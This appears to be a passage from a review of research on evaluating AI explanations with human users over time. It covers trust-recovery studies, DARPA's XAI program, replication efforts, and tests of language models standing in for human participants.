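In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) followed 171 people for seven days. Participants used a simulated assistant that recommended material to help them learn texts for quizzes. Two of the four groups could read a short explanation of how the assistant worked.

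Two groups received a bad recommendation from the assistant on the fourth day. The group with explanations also learned that one of the assistant's algorithms had been inaccurate. The table gives average trust scores around that day.

| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, with explanations | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, without explanations | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Fault on day 4, with explanations | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
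| Fault on day 4, without explanations | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Explanations did not prevent the loss of trust, but people who had them regained all of it by the next day, while those without them regained less than half. An evaluator comparing the two faulty systems would have seen no benefit from explanations on day 4 but a gap of five points on day 5. The gap is uncertain, since each average has a standard error of more than two points. Zafari and colleagues also report that people tended to find the system more trustworthy when explanations were available, even if they did not open them, in which case the added trust can't come from anything the explanations taught.

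Trust also changes when people use a system for their own work. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it on seven days within two weeks. The study tested ways of showing uncertainty, not explanations of the AI's reasoning. Drivers trusted the tool more when they found its estimates accurate. Showing ranges of possible earnings also increased trust, although the researchers had expected the ranges to reduce it by making errors more visible.

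*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Adde and colleagues, 2025) is an 18-month case study of hospital clinicians and the developers of an AI that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians trusted the AI when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they did not need a detailed account of how it worked. The researchers discovered this by watching clinicians use successive prototypes. A yearly questionnaire written in advance could easily have missed it. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show how much any version of the explanations improved clinicians' decisions.

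*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts grew to trust an AI even though they recognized its imperfections. It adds that long-term studies have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they keep their ability to judge cases without it. Evaluators with returning participants could test this by having them judge some cases without AI every year.

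### What DARPA gained and lost

DARPA dropped its common test problems because it decided that exploring many approaches across many areas would be more valuable. The program could then study drone missions, chest X-rays and fake news, and each team could choose a task that suited its explanations. Gunning told TechTalks that he wanted teams to adopt the latest techniques as they appeared, so that the program would not end with obsolete technology. Fixed test problems could have made such changes harder.

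The lack of common problems made it hard to compare teams and to follow a single team's progress. Oregon State, for example, went from scoring predictions and descriptions in 4-Towers to counting statements and faults in Tug-of-War. These results can't show whether the team's explanations improved. DARPA's Explanation Scoring System can't show this either, because it graded the design of the studies.

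DARPA could have measured progress without giving every team the same problems, by having each team keep its 2018 system as a reference and test it again with later participants. This would have shown whether each team was improving, though not which team had the best explanations. DARPA collected code, papers and reports from the program in a public toolkit, so researchers may still be able to rebuild some of the systems.

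### Shared measures and replication

At the 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, Nava Tintarev reported that XAI has few replications, which are studies that repeat an earlier one to see whether its result holds. Tintarev's group has run a series of them on systems that make recommendations to groups of people. The work drew attention to choices that can affect the result, including the baseline, the complexity of the task, and whether each participant sees one version or several.

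The seminar's main proposal was for researchers to share definitions and reusable study designs. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, and analyzing each question separately because some are harder than others. Separate analysis would also help with yearly comparisons, since a team that replaces two of ten questions can still compare the answers to the other eight.

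In one of the seminar's designs, nurses decide which of ten patients should get an available intensive care bed. They choose alone first and then see the AI's ranking. One group sees only the ranking, while two others also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI is right in 80 percent of cases, and the researchers report performance separately for its correct and incorrect recommendations. Another team could test new explanations with the same design and know what to keep constant.

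Shared measures are not enough to make scores comparable. In the seminar's tumor study, the AI is right 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the nurse study. If both studies used the same trust questionnaire, a higher score for the tumor system might only mean that it made fewer mistakes. Researchers can more safely compare how much explanations change the score in each study, but the size of that change also depends on how difficult the task is. To measure progress directly, they would need to reuse the same cases. The seminar produced study designs but no fixed set of cases or schedule for repeating them.

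### A task that researchers have reused

No recurring evaluation of explanations with human users seems to have kept the same tasks from year to year. The closest example may be the Alien Zoo, a game that several XAI studies have used. *For Better or Worse* (2023) used it to test whether novices learn most from counterfactual explanations that describe a better outcome, a worse one, or a mixture of both.

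The game is set in an unfamiliar world where ordinary knowledge helps little. This suits it to repeated studies because later participants are unlikely to start with an advantage. The researchers used public data from an earlier study with the same game to calculate how many people they needed. They excluded anyone who had taken part in a previous study with the game, which removed practice effects, and analyzed data from 158 people.

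Other evaluators could reuse the Alien Zoo experiment, but it is not a yearly evaluation. Its artificial setting also limits what a better score would mean, because an explanation that helps people learn the rules of an invented world might not help a radiologist who already knows a lot about lungs.

### Systems that change within months

A yearly evaluation can be out of date before its results appear. DARPA's two ethics reviews alone could take four to nine months, and companies may replace a language model in less time. Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* that repeating a reliance study for every model revision would require new participants each time.

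Some results stay valid longer than others. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, texts from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol raised perceived understanding by similar amounts, so people's response to fluent explanations may change more slowly than the models. But a finding that users accept, say, 40 percent of a model's mistakes may not apply to the next version, which will make different mistakes.

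A yearly cycle is therefore better suited to studying people and types of explanation than to approving a particular product. Evaluators could run a short test after each major update and save the reference system and larger samples for the yearly round. They would need ethics approval that covers several versions of the system, and they should record which version each participant used.

### Language models as simulated participants

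Language models could make testing between yearly rounds much cheaper by answering in place of people. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), seven models repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations. They reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but agreement varied by model.

In November 2026, Kenny and colleagues published a larger test, with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. They mostly compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

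| Task | Average across models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from explained examples | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Classifying cases with AI advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rating interest in a recommended movie | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Improving an AI model | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rating advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |
| All five | 0.65 | 0.31 to 0.88 |

The average of 0.65 is less impressive than it looks. Three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and a random ranking of three has a positive correlation half the time. The loan score measures how strongly a model's willingness to follow advice fell as the required changes grew. It doesn't directly compare models with people, whose willingness fell only moderately, so a model with a higher score isn't necessarily more like them. The researchers also left a second advice task out of their main results because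 the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference.

To compare years, an evaluator needs simulated participants that reproduce the size of the effect as well as the ranking. In the two-year example, people did better with explanations than without them in both years, so the ranking stayed the same even though the effect halved.

Wang and Hu tested this with an earlier study called Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the full answer or look it up themselves. The published results give 15 reliance rates, covering five subjects and three levels of certainty in the AI's wording. The most accurate model's predictions were off by 22.5 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 27.2 points from guessing the overall human average every time.

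It did even worse on the differences between subjects, such as whether people relied on the AI more for mathematics than for law. Its average error was 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5. They tested openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, which are weaker than the best models in the study by Kenny and colleagues. The task also varied the AI's wording instead of its explanations. Newer models might do better, but they would need to be tested.

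*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that neither using larger models nor simply combining models reliably improved agreement with human results. Repeated use may be especially hard to simulate. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people as a system adapted to their writing preferences over repeated interactions. It found hints of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's writing and judgments.

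Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that small changes in wording could make models' answers diverge from people's. They recommend checking models against human answers for every new use. Doing so removes much of the saving for a single study, but a yearly program could check a model against each human round and use it until the next round.

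Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to decide which explanations to test on people. With about 100 responses per condition, a model reproduced 93 percent of the comparisons it made with all the data. More responses make a model's ranking more stable, but not closer to a human ranking. Evaluators could store a model and reuse it for years to compare systems with the same simulated participants. Because the model would not change, they could not use it to measure how real users had changed since the last round.
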